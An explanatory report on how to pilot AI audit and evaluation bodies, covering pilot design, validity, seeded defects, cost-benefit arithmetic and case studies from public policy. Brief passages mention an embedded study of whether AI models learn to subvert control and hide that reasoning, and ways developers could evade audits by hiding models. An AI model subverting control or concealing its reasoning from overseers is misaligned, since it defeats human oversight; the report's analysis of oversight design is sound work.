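# Piloting AI oversight institutions before wider deployment

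## What is being tested when an oversight institution is piloted

An AI oversight institution is a body with a mandate, staff and procedures for checking AI developers or AI systems, and for reporting or acting on what it finds. Auditors, evaluation institutes and regulators are examples. A pilot is a trial of such an institution's design and procedures, limited in time and participants, to inform a decision about wider use. If the decision is yes, a roll-out extends the institution to everyone it should cover.

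In late 2026, the overseers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are few and varied. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. There are also specialist evaluators outside the companies, many of them non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, put their number at a few dozen organisations worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit some of them as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to internal models, records or staff.

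The United States also has a government institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), within the Commerce Department. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Regulators have the smallest part in outside evaluation. NPR found no law that requires developers to admit outside evaluators, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends them to large developers. Six American companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

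### The parts of an overseer

An oversight institution has six parts, and any of them can fail while the others work. The mandate defines whom the institution may examine, for what, and on whose authority. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broad mandate that covers misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally.

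Access means what the staff may see and for how long. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with employees. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release but got four. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs twenty days or more.

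An oversight institution's methods for turning access into findings are tests, document reviews, interviews, and rules about how much evidence is enough. The staff who apply them need both expertise and independence from the company, which are hard to combine in a field this small. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

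For reporting, Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The public version can come with a redaction statement, in which the assessor notes whether the withheld information mattered to its conclusions.

The last thing to test is the consequences an institution can impose. A non-profit evaluator can publish its findings. A regulator may be able to fine a company or stop a release, and a state can sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general counted as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A pilot with volunteers will barely test these consequences, because few developers will agree to face real penalties.

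### The overseer is the object under test

A pilot of an oversight institution tests the overseers. The developers and their models serve as test material, and the aim is to learn whether the auditors notice what is wrong and how much effort that takes. By contrast, when a hospital tries out a diagnostic model on one ward, it is testing the model and largely assumes that its own checks work.

These two questions are easy to confuse because the same people produce the evidence for both. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether evaluations can elicit such subversion, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Any answers would be findings about OpenAI's models and safeguards,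 but whether six people with four months and restricted access can reach reliable answers is a question about the oversight arrangement. Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is the part of the agreement that bears on this second question.

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly objected to the arrangement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the outside assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it will share what it learns, which comes close to conceding that the programme is also testing the procedure.

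Assessing companies instead of single models does not change this by itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses companies, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. But a pilot of METR itself would have to test whether a second team with the same documents would reach the same conclusions, and whether METR would have noticed if a company had withheld a relevant record.

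A clean audit report cannot show whether auditors are able to find flaws, because it reads the same whether there was nothing to find or they missed something. One remedy is to plant flaws on purpose, called seeded defects, and count how many the auditors find. A seeded defect might be a week missing from a monitoring log, or a test result copied from an older model.

From here on, this report uses an invented example with fixed numbers. A new audit body must cover 40 AI developers, 8 large and 32 small. It first runs a one-year pilot with 10 volunteer developers, 6 large and 4 small. Each audit contains 5 deliberately planted defects. Auditing a large developer takes 400 hours of staff time, and auditing a small one takes 150.

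| | Large | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers the body must cover | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Volunteers in the pilot | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Seeded defects in the pilot | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Hours per audit | 400 | 150 | |
| Hours for the pilot | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Hours to audit everyone once | 3,200 | 4,800 | 8,000 |

If the auditors find only a few of the 50 defects, that counts against the auditors but is not evidence about the developers.

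### Arrangements that resemble a pilot

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which firms develop or test products with a regulator's guidance for a limited time. The EU's AI Act provides for such sandboxes. A sandbox tests the firm's product. The regulator may well learn something about its own procedures, but unless someone records how the regulator performed, the sandbox provides little evidence about the regulator.

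A phase-in is harder to distinguish from a pilot. It is a roll-out already decided on, in which duties begin on different dates for different parties. In its first year it can look exactly like a pilot, because a few developers undergo audits while the rest wait. The difference is that a pilot's results can still change the policy. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of government pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, reserved the word "pilot" for rigorous early evaluation of a policy that is still open to adjustment. Jowell's panel surveyed nine departments and identified well over 100 trials from about five years. It found that officials had used the word for several schemes whose content ministers had already fixed. Jowell thought a pilot was redundant in such cases and advised against running one. A pilot in his sense needs something like a stage gate, a decision point with criteria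 fixed in advance for expanding, revising or stopping.

In a simulation, the auditors work on made-up material, such as the files of a fictitious company and a scripted incident. A simulation is cheap, and the organisers can plant as many defects as they like. However, it doesn't involve a real developer with trade secrets to protect and a release date to meet. Organisers can also plant defects in a real audit, which makes that part of the audit a simulation.

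A demonstration shows others how to do something that its organisers already believe in. The organisers choose the most capable participants and do not expect them to fail.

Labels are little help in telling whether an arrangement is a genuine pilot. Jowell advised against calling genuine pilots "trailblazers" or "pathfinders", because such names raise expectations and make neutral evaluation harder, and one minister told the review that he or she had been offered a choice of tags. AI companies' labels are not much clearer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces its "pilot embedded assessors". "First phase" suggests that another phase will follow, while "pilot" suggests that this is undecided. Which word fits depends on whether any result could lead OpenAI to change or drop the arrangement.

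### Why people run pilots, and what happens when they have several reasons

Jowell distinguished process pilots, which explore whether and how a policy can be delivered in practice, from impact pilots, which measure its effects against what would have happened without it. In the invented example, a process pilot would test whether developers hand over the records and whether 400 hours are enough for a large audit. An impact pilot would need to compare audited developers with similar unaudited ones to see whether the audits make anyone safer. The count of seeded defects falls between the two. It measures how well the auditors detect flaws, but they could find all 50 without any developer changing its practices.

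People also run pilots for reasons that have little to do with testing a policy. *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) drew on 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents from three English health and social care programmes, and identified four purposes. Two of them, experimentation and learning, correspond roughly to Jowell's impact and process pilots. The other two were demonstration and early implementation, in which the pilot is simply the first stage of the policy. Throughout, officials also wanted evidence that would persuade sceptical professionals. Jowell had found another motive, which was to put off a decision in the hope that the problem would go away.

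All three programmes had more than one purpose, and this caused difficulties in each. The Individual Budgets pilots gave people who needed social care a sum of money to buy their own services. In thirteen local authorities, evaluators randomly assigned users to a budget or to the usual services. In October 2006, with the trial under way, a new minister announced that budgets would soon become national policy. Local staff then had to prepare for budgets as routine while explaining to the control group why it could not have them yet. A more basic problem was that nobody had an established way to work out how large a budget should be, so the evaluators had set out to measure the effect of an incomplete procedure.

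The Whole System Demonstrators tested remote health monitoring in three areas. Some local managers had applied to show others how to do it well, but ended up in a randomised trial of over 6,000 participants that excluded patients who already used the technology. The trial assumed equipoise, or real uncertainty about whether the technology works, while the Department of Health was paying for a network that encouraged other health organisations to consider investing in it.

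The remaining programme, the Partnerships for Older People Projects, went wrong because the department changed the question it wanted the evaluation to answer. Twenty-nine partnerships set up more than 600 very different projects to keep older people out of hospital, and the department at first wanted to learn which kinds worked where. After choosing its evaluators, it asked instead whether the programme as a whole was effective. By then it was too late to select control groups, so the evaluators had to construct a comparison from a general household survey.

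Three programmes from one department cannot show how often this happens. But they were among the more rigorously evaluated English pilots of their time, and Ettelt and colleagues picked them partly because officials were comfortable talking about them, so less careful pilots probably do no better.

A pilot can reasonably have more than one purpose. Jowell notes that many pilots test process and impact together, and the Individual Budgets case suggests testing them in sequence, first getting the procedure to work and then measuring what it achieves. Ettelt and colleagues suggest that vagueness about purpose can also be useful because it helps keep together people who want different things, and that local managers may be more willing to join a pilot that nobody calls an experiment. The same could easily be true of AI developers.

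Trying to find out whether something works while also promoting it undermines the test. Suppose that six months into the hypothetical pilot, the government announces audits for all 40 developers from the following January. The audit body now has a reason to want a high detection count, and the volunteers have a reason to treat each audit as practice for the real thing. A poor result in December would embarrass everyone involved, but the wider audits would still go ahead.

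### Internal and external validity

A pilot has internal validity if its result is true of its own participants. If someone at a volunteer company tells the auditors where the planted flaws are, the count is wrong even for the ten companies in the pilot. The trial of remote monitoring excluded existing users to protect internal validity, because people who already had the equipment could not show the effect of receiving it.

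External validity is whether a result holds for other participants, places or times. In the invented pilot, 10 audits take 3,000 hours, an accurately measured average of 300 hours each. Applying that average to all 40 developers gives a budget of 12,000 hours, but the true requirement is 8,000. The estimate is too high because large developers make up 60% of the pilot but only 20% of the population.

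Counting large and small audits separately removes that error. Site selection bias in general is harder to remove. It arises when the first participants differ from later ones in ways that affect the result. The four small developers that volunteered may keep tidier records than the 28 that did not, and the table would not show this. One of Jowell's cases, the Earnings Top-Up pilot, had this problem by design. It tested a benefit for low-paid workers in areas that officials had selected because they expected the largest effect there.

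A result can also fail to carry over because the new setting lacks a support factor, a local condition the institution needs to produce its effect. English and Welsh pilots of court-ordered drug treatment had gone well enough for a national roll-out, but when the Scottish Executive ran its own pilots in Glasgow and Fife, the evaluators found that some areas lacked suitable treatment facilities. An audit body's support factors include developers that keep useful logs and someone inside each company with the authority to fix the problems auditors find.

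## Deciding whether to pilot or to start at full scale

A pilot can reveal missing support factors before a roll-out depends on them, but it costs money and leaves most developers unaudited while it runs. It is worth running only if its result could change the decision about roll-out, and if the gain from a better decision, which decision theorists call the value of information, outweighs the expense and delay.

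### The calculation

Suppose the government behind the invented audit body thinks its design has a 60% chance of working. Auditing all 40 developers is worth +100 units if the design works and −80 if it doesn't. The loss covers wasted effort and the harm from people trusting bad audits. Immediate roll-out then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

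The pilot costs 5, and the delay to the roll-out reduces the benefits of a working design by 15. A working design passes the pilot 90% of the time, and one that doesn't work passes 30% of the time. The government rolls out the design only if it passes.

| What happens | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design works and passes | 0.54 | 85 | 45.9 |
| Design works but does not pass | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
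| Design doesn't work but passes | 0.12 | -80 | -9.6 |
| Design doesn't work and does not pass | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the pilot | | | -5 |
| Total | | | 31.3 |

The pilot beats immediate roll-out by 3.3. It gains 22.4 by stopping bad designs and loses 6 by stopping good ones, a net gain of 16.4. Running the pilot subtracts 5 from that, and the delay subtracts another 8.1, which is 15 multiplied by the 54% chance that there are benefits for it to delay.

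If the loss from waiting is *d* instead of 15, the pilot is worth 0.54 × (100 − *d*) − 14.6. This value falls to 28 when *d* is about 21, and if *d* is higher, the government should start at full scale immediately.

The pilot also loses its advantage if the government is slightly more confident at the start. At 65% instead of 60%, immediate roll-out would be worth 37 and the pilot 36.3. Above about 87%, roll-out would still look worthwhile after a bad pilot result, so the result could not change the decision. Below about 24%, even a good result would not justify going ahead. Immediate roll-out is also better if more than about 40% of designs that don't work would pass the pilot, which is more likely when the volunteers have unusually tidy records.

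The calculation undervalues pilots in one respect, because it assumes that rejected designs are abandoned. If the audit body could revise them until they were worth 30 on average, the pilot's value would rise by 0.34 × 30, or about 10, and it would remain worthwhile until the loss from delay reached 40. Nobody can estimate such figures precisely for a real AI regulator. But the calculation shows which disagreements matter, and officials can at least ask whether waiting would lose closer to a tenth of the benefits or half.

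### How long a design stays useful

If a working design brings equal benefits each year until it becomes obsolete, a loss of 15 from delay corresponds roughly to a one-year pilot of a design that lasts between six and seven years. The break-even loss is 21, so the design has to last almost five years to justify a one-year pilot. It would have to last about 19 months to justify a four-month pilot, the length of Apollo Research's project inside OpenAI.

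Regulators' pilots usually last longer than four months. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) reports that British sandboxes ran for 6 to 12 months and French ones for up to two years. A two-year pilot would make sense only for a design that lasts more than nine years.

AI models change much faster than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of language models' capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, the leader would change about seven times during a one-year pilot. That figure somewhat overstates the pace, because Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a change, even one within the margin of error. But the best score has grown almost twice as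 fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch.

An audit procedure can remain useful after a new leading model is released, even if some of its technical tests don't. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may be useless within months because every new model passes it. Rules about which records auditors can see, or how they interview staff, should last much longer, and so should findings about whether auditors notice a missing week in a monitoring log. It therefore seems sensible to pilot the access rules and the procedure for reviewing records, and to let auditors replace the technical tests as they go, since a year spent validating a fixed set of tests would probably be wasted.

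### Postponed protection and false assurance

The obvious argument against a pilot is that it delays protection. In the invented example, 30 developers continue to release models for a year without an audit. If an audit would have prevented a serious accident in that year, better audits later will not undo the accident. Sometimes there is no time for a pilot. The White House accord sets a year-end deadline for hiring external auditors, so any learning will have to happen during the real audits.

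The amount of protection a pilot postpones depends on which developers it covers. The invented pilot includes 6 of the 8 large developers. If almost all the danger came from large developers, and if a pilot audit protected people as well as a later one, the pilot would postpone only a quarter of the protection. The loss from the delay would then be 3.75 instead of 15, and the pilot would be worth 37.4. This estimate is probably too generous to the pilot, since the developers that volunteer may be the ones that least need an audit.

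Defenders of pilots reply that an untested institution may not protect anyone. It may even do harm by giving false assurance, for example if a board approves a release because the audit was clean, or a legislature decides that it has dealt with the problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) cites the credit-rating agencies before 2008 as an example of unreliable checks in another industry, since they took their fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. But those agencies had been rating securities for decades, so a lack of trial runs doesn't explain their failure. A pilot is better at catching an incompetent auditor than one that becomes dependent on its clients over many years.

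Whether a pilot is the better choice depends largely on how bad a failed roll-out would be. If an audit body that doesn't work merely wastes money, so that the loss is 20 instead of 80, immediate roll-out is worth 52 and the pilot only 38.5. If false assurance is so harmful that the loss is 150, immediate roll-out is worth nothing and the pilot is still worth 22.9. People who disagree about the size of this loss can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to pilot the audits, even if they agree about everything else, including the chance that the audits work.

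### A full start with a review or expiry date

The government could also audit everyone immediately but make the arrangement easy to change. A review clause requires someone to re-examine a law by a set date, and an expiry (or sunset) clause ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the example, an immediate start would beat the pilot if such a clause cut the loss from a failed roll-out from 80 to below about 68. This would be true even if the roll-out after a pilot had the same clause. The clause looks like an attractive alternative because the reduction needed is small.

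Governments often fail to carry out the reviews they promise. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that updated their rules as knowledge improved. To count as planned adaptation, a programme needed a prior commitment to re-evaluate the policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that re-evaluation. They found 32 reported initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They excluded more than half, either because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or because it made no substantive change to the rules. The excluded initiatives included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Only five of the 32 met the whole definition.

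Some of the other agencies changed rules without collecting evidence about their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its own rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

The best of the five was the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for air quality. Congress required the agency to review its health standards every five years. The agency regularly missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. But the reviews changed policy. The agency first regulated visible smoke, then particles smaller than 10 micrometres and later those smaller than 2.5, as studies showed that small particles did more damage. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews.

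McCray and colleagues found that agencies did not adopt such systems on their own, but had them imposed by outsiders such as Congress. Agencies worried about looking inconsistent and about spending scarce money on old rules, and a rule that may soon disappear is hard to enforce. In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. So a review clause for an AI audit body should probably name an outside reviewer and fund the research. The American reviews of nutrition standards, for example, were done about every five years but became irregular after their core funding ended in 1995.

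A five-year cycle would also be slow for AI. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a conference report, starts from this "pacing problem", the difficulty of keeping regulation up to date with technology. Reviews triggered by events may work better than reviews on a fixed date. The National Transportation Safety Board, another of the five programmes, keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. An AI audit body could similarly investigate whenever a developer has a serious incident that auditors failed to anticipate in a recent audit.

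An expiry clause guards against neglect by making the law lapse if nobody acts. It can also persuade sceptics to vote for the law, since the old situation will return by default. But a good institution can disappear because the legislature is busy or hostile. Developers may also put off expensive changes if they expect the audits to end, and good auditors may not want a job that could end in two years.

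Ranchordás describes a Dutch experiment that started at full scale with a planned end date but gave no reliable answer. In 2012, a law deregulated dental prices across the whole country, so there was no group of patients with regulated prices for comparison. Political pressure ended the experiment early, and the government disregarded the regulator's preliminary evaluation, which in any case could not show whether deregulation would have worked. The dentists' association lost in court and then complained to the national ombudsman.

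Some questions about AI audits depend less on a comparison group. If the invented body audited all 40 developers at once, it could still plant defects in every audit and count how many its staff found. It could also measure how long small audits take without relying on volunteers. But it would find it much harder to tell whether the audits made developers safer, because there would be no unaudited developers to compare with the audited ones.

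Starting at full scale has a legal advantage. A compulsory pilot imposes duties on some companies but not on their competitors, so the government has to justify the difference. Ranchordás notes that French constitutional judges have accepted unequal treatment in experiments when the law precisely defines their scope, conditions and evaluation. She argues that a badly designed experiment can fail legally as well as scientifically, because it restricts equal treatment without producing useful knowledge. A statute with staged start dates also treats companies differently for a while, but it can serve its purpose without producing any knowledge.

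### A full start without sanctions

The audit body could instead audit all 40 developers but impose no penalties in the first year. Mistakes by the auditors would do less damage, and small developers could learn which records they need. Unlike a pilot with volunteers, this would include developers that would rather not take part. But it would require all 8,000 hours of staff time instead of the pilot's 3,000, so it is a poor choice if the audit body doesn't yet have enough competent staff.

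The Transportation Safety Board's record suggests that an overseer can have considerable influence through recommendations alone. The board has issued more than 10,000, and McCray and colleagues cite a congressional report which found that the relevant authorities had adopted over 80% of them. However, the board works alongside the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. An AI audit body without such a regulator behind it might get less cooperation. A year without sanctions also doesn't show how developers behave once a bad report can block a release, and some may then hide more.

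### Computer simulation

A computer simulation avoids almost all of the delay. Exercises with fictitious company files still need real auditors, but a computer simulation replaces the auditors and developers too. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a "policy simulation laboratory" in which artificial firms respond to a proposed rule. Among other things, it would test for compliance theatre, where firms complete the required steps without becoming safer.

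Dave and colleagues built a simulation of the market for AI evaluation. It contains six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers, and runs for 40 simulated months. The developers, funders and regulator are run by language models in one version and by fixed rules in another. The researchers used the simulation to compare how closely scores on public and private benchmarks matched what users got from the models. The evaluator withholds the questions and scoring weights of the private benchmarks.

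In the runs with language models, keeping benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other 3. The private versions weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. For instance, a benchmark of clinical reasoning mostly rewarded knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, in which the simulated developers had invested heavily, so scores rose although users were no better off.

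This is a useful warning for anyone who plans to rely on secret tests, but the result depends on the modellers' choices. When they included a test of domain expertise among the initial benchmarks, the gap for clinical reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. In a separate experiment, they let the evaluator charge developers for submissions. The market became more concentrated in the rule-based version and less concentrated with language models, but neither effect was well established, and the language-model version had only two pairs of runs.

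So far, the simulation is even less useful for audits. Dave and colleagues outline, but have not run, a study in which a developer promises to spend a certain share of its budget on safety and a regulator later checks, with a penalty for breaking the promise. Their model also doesn't include regulators discovering hidden failures during an audit, which is the main thing the invented audit body needs to test. They acknowledge these limits, writing that the simulation "predicts no real market".

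Simulations of this type also lack good checks against reality. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed the field and found that modellers pay too little attention to validation. Language models may make the problem worse, because it is hard to tell why a simulated actor made a decision. The pilot in the calculation above was valuable because good designs passed it more often than bad ones, and nobody knows whether good designs for an audit body would also pass a simulation more often. So a simulation can suggest what could go wrong and what to look for in a pilot, but it is weak evidence for skipping one.

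### When a pilot is the wrong tool

Governments sometimes pilot a policy they have already settled on, against Jowell's advice. In 2019, the French Council of State reviewed two decades of legal experiments and found serious flaws in most of them, according to Ranchordás. Officials used some of them to support decisions they had already made, and authorities sometimes extended a measure before its trial had ended. In the Netherlands, some experiments became permanent law despite clearly negative results. A government that intends to adopt a policy regardless of the pilot's results would do better to start at full scale and spend the pilot's budget on a proper review.

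Pilots are also bad at detecting rare failures. Suppose the auditors' methods would miss a disastrous flaw at one developer in every hundred each year. A one-year pilot with 10 developers has about a 10% chance of including such a case. With all 40, the chance is still only about 33%. Medicine has the same problem. Drug trials follow a small and fairly healthy group of patients, and McCray and colleagues note that one could say the real trial begins when millions of others start taking the drug. The American system for spotting side effects after approval was weak because busy doctors had little incentive to report them, and the painkiller Vioxx was among the drugs that led to calls for reform. An AI audit body needs incident reporting that continues after roll-out to catch failures this rare, even if the pilot goes well.

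Some effects appear only when everyone takes part. A pilot with ten volunteer companies cannot show whether compulsory audits would push small developers out of the market or whether there are enough auditors for 40 companies. If those are the main doubts, a temporary full-scale start is more informative, provided that its failure would not do lasting damage. If the main worry is false assurance, and there is time before the next important releases, a short pilot of the parts that change slowly is better.

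## Writing the test plan and choosing the participants

A pilot's test plan starts with a list of the institution's parts, because an overall score would not show which of them had failed. For each part, the organisers choose a question to answer and something to measure, and they write down what would count as success and as failure before the first audit begins.

### A question, a measure and a pass mark

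Most of what organisers want to know comes down to five questions. Can the work be done? Are its findings accurate? Does it change what developers do? What does it cost? Can a developer game it? One could ask all five about each of an institution's six parts, but ten audits will not answer thirty questions. It is more practical to ask each part the question it seems most likely to fail. For the invented audit body, the plan might look like this:

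| Part | Question | Measure | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can it be done? | Share of requested records that arrive within ten working days | 90% or more | Under 70% |
| Methods | Is it accurate? | Seeded defects found, out of 50 | 35 or more, including at least 12 of the 20 at small developers | Under 25 |
| Reporting | Does it change behaviour? | Lapses in 20 safety procedures after six months, at developers already audited and at those still waiting | At least a third fewer at audited developers | No fewer at audited developers |
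| Staff | What does it cost? | Average hours per audit | Up to 480 (large) and 180 (small) | Over 600 (large) or 225 (small) |
| Mandate | Can it be gamed? | Models that appear in computing records but not on the developer's own list | None | Some at three or more developers |

The sixth part, consequences, is missing because volunteers rarely agree to real penalties. If the result for a part falls between success and failure, the audit body revises that part and tests it again.

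The test for gaming needs information that the developer did not prepare for the auditors. A developer can keep a model out of an audit by leaving it off the list it gives the auditors. They will not notice unless they compare the list with another source, such as records of what ran on the company's computers.

The pass mark for accuracy determines how often the pilot will lead to the wrong decision. With a pass mark of 35 out of 50, auditors who find 80% of such defects in the long run would pass about 97% of the time, and auditors who find only 65% would pass 28% of the time. If the government considers 65% too low, that 28% is its chance of approving a design it should reject, which is close to the 30% assumed in the calculation about whether to run the pilot. Raising the pass mark to 37 cuts this chance to 12%, but the better auditors would then fail 11% of the time instead of 3%. These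 figures assume that finding one defect doesn't make finding another more likely. In practice, the five defects in one audit share a team and a filing system, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Without the separate minimum for small developers, the auditors could pass with 35 defects found, 27 of the 30 at large developers and only 8 of the 20 at small ones. That pass would be misleading because 32 of the 40 developers they will eventually audit are small.

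Setting these marks early matters because, without an agreed pass mark, supporters and critics of the audit body could both claim that the pilot proved them right. If the auditors found 28 defects, supporters could say that they found more than half, and critics could say that they missed almost half.

### Questions that pilots leave untested

Australia's pilot of an AI assurance framework for its own government left several of the five questions unanswered. The framework relies on self-assessment, which is a weaker form of oversight than an outside audit. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *DTA pilots new AI assurance framework* (2024), officials who want to use an AI system first complete a short threshold assessment. They can stop there if they rate every risk as low, but otherwise they continue to a full assessment against Australia's AI ethics principles. Government bodies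 of different sizes volunteered to try the draft, starting in September 2024.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* records 43 assessments from the 21 participating bodies. Of these, 22 ended at the threshold stage, 14 went further, and the participants did not specify the type of the other 7. None of the 14 longer assessments completed the legal review or reached the end. Feedback on the legal section therefore came mostly from people who had read it without using it. The agency extended the pilot from two months to three, but government bodies often take many more months to develop and approve an AI project. The pilot was also too short to test the rule that officials must repeat the assessment when a system changes substantially. The organisers could have avoided part of this problem by recruiting a few projects that were already close to legal review.

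The agency designed the pilot to study how people completed the assessment and did not test whether their answers were right. Participants found the risk section difficult, and the agency suspects that some of them knew too little about AI risks and rated cases as low-risk when they deserved a full assessment. An independent expert could have re-rated a sample of the 22 threshold cases to see how often this happened.

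The evidence about usefulness and behaviour comes from 23 survey responses submitted by 16 of the 21 bodies. Nearly 60% of respondents rated the process useful, though none gave it the top mark. About two-thirds said it had helped them identify risks their existing procedures would have missed, and 41% said it had led to changes in their project. These results are encouraging, but the respondents were judging their own work. None of the agency's five objectives for the pilot includes a figure below which the framework would have failed.

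A badly designed survey question lost much of the information on how long the assessment took. In nearly nine in ten responses, the time needed to fill in the document was five working days or less. In one, it was more than 20 working days and involved over 20 officials. But the survey had a single text box for both the time spent on the document and the time spent on the whole process, and about half of the responses didn't clearly include the time for the whole process, which a government needs to know before it makes an assessment compulsory.

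The pilot was also meant to inform that decision. The Digital Transformation Agency recommended a way of making assessments mandatory, with some flexibility for different government bodies. Participants had said clear and consistent requirements would help them adopt AI and build public trust. Some worried about the burden of assessing every system already in use, but the agency thought minimum requirements should apply to all AI use. Participants had rated only two cases as high-risk, so the agency found no strong evidence for a central body to oversee such cases. It said the question might need another look if they became more common.

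These recommendations may be sensible, but they rest more on participants' opinions and the agency's judgement than on measured results. Two high-risk cases among volunteers who were mostly still exploring simple uses of AI are weak evidence on whether central oversight is needed. Compulsion would also give officials a reason to game the threshold assessment, since a low rating saves weeks of work. The volunteers had less reason to do that because they had joined to test the form.

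The pilot was more useful for improving the form. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) used the findings to prepare a clearer version with a new name, which is meant to show that the tool adds to existing risk management and does not replace it.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a procedure that is closer to outside auditing, with assessors who don't belong to the team that built the system. The assessors interview people in every role from executive to end user, and collect data, code and documents. They then grade each stage of the project on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the team's process and for the outcome. One of the four possible overall verdicts is that the assessors had too little access to judge, so a lack of access isn't counted as a good or bad result.

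The researchers applied the procedure to two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The second was a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven. The first trial exposed gaps in the interview questions, which they filled before starting the second.

The interviews found real problems. Leaders at the private firm had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was feasible, and the team had not properly consulted its intended users. But the firm had already shut the tool down, and it is easier to find faults in a project that has failed than in one whose outcome is still unknown. There was no list of known problems to check the findings against, so nobody knows how many the assessors missed. The assessors also did not collect the data, performance results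 or documentation of either system. The procedure is supposed to grade outcomes as well as process, so a large part of it remains untested.

Kim and colleagues also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked whether the procedure would work. The experts were mostly positive, though some expected different assessors to reach different judgements. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The researchers recruited the experts partly through their professional contacts. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsored part of the research.

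The researchers describe their evidence as exploratory. They think a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years that compares organisations using the procedure with others that carry on as before. A cheaper test that would already help is to have two teams assess the same system without talking to each other, then count how often their grades agree.

### Volunteers and site selection bias

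The organisations in both tests were willing and fairly easy to reach. An AI audit body will probably start with volunteers too, because a voluntary pilot needs no new law. Repeating the pilot with more volunteers may not correct for any peculiarities of the first few. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, found a case in which ten repetitions were not enough.

Allcott studied a programme in which Opower, a company that worked with American electricity utilities, sent households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save energy. Utilities usually selected the recipients at random from a larger group, so each site provided a reliable estimate of the letters' effect on its own customers. By February 2013 there had been 111 such trials at 58 utilities, with 8.6 million households.

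In the first ten trials, which covered about 508,000 households, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. In the next 101, the average reduction was 1.26%. Allcott tried to predict the later result from the first ten sites in two ways, one of which reweighted the early households to resemble the later ones. The predictions were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. Adjusting for electric heating pushed the prediction further above the actual result, because electric heating was more common among the later households and had gone with larger savings at the early sites.

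Most of the selection seems to have happened without anyone trying to make the programme look good. Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited for the early results, and the letters later had less effect on their customers. Many utilities also deliberately began with the households that used the most electricity, so each further group within the same utility saved about 0.09 percentage points less on average. But the utilities' known characteristics explained just under a third of the decline in savings between earlier and later sites.

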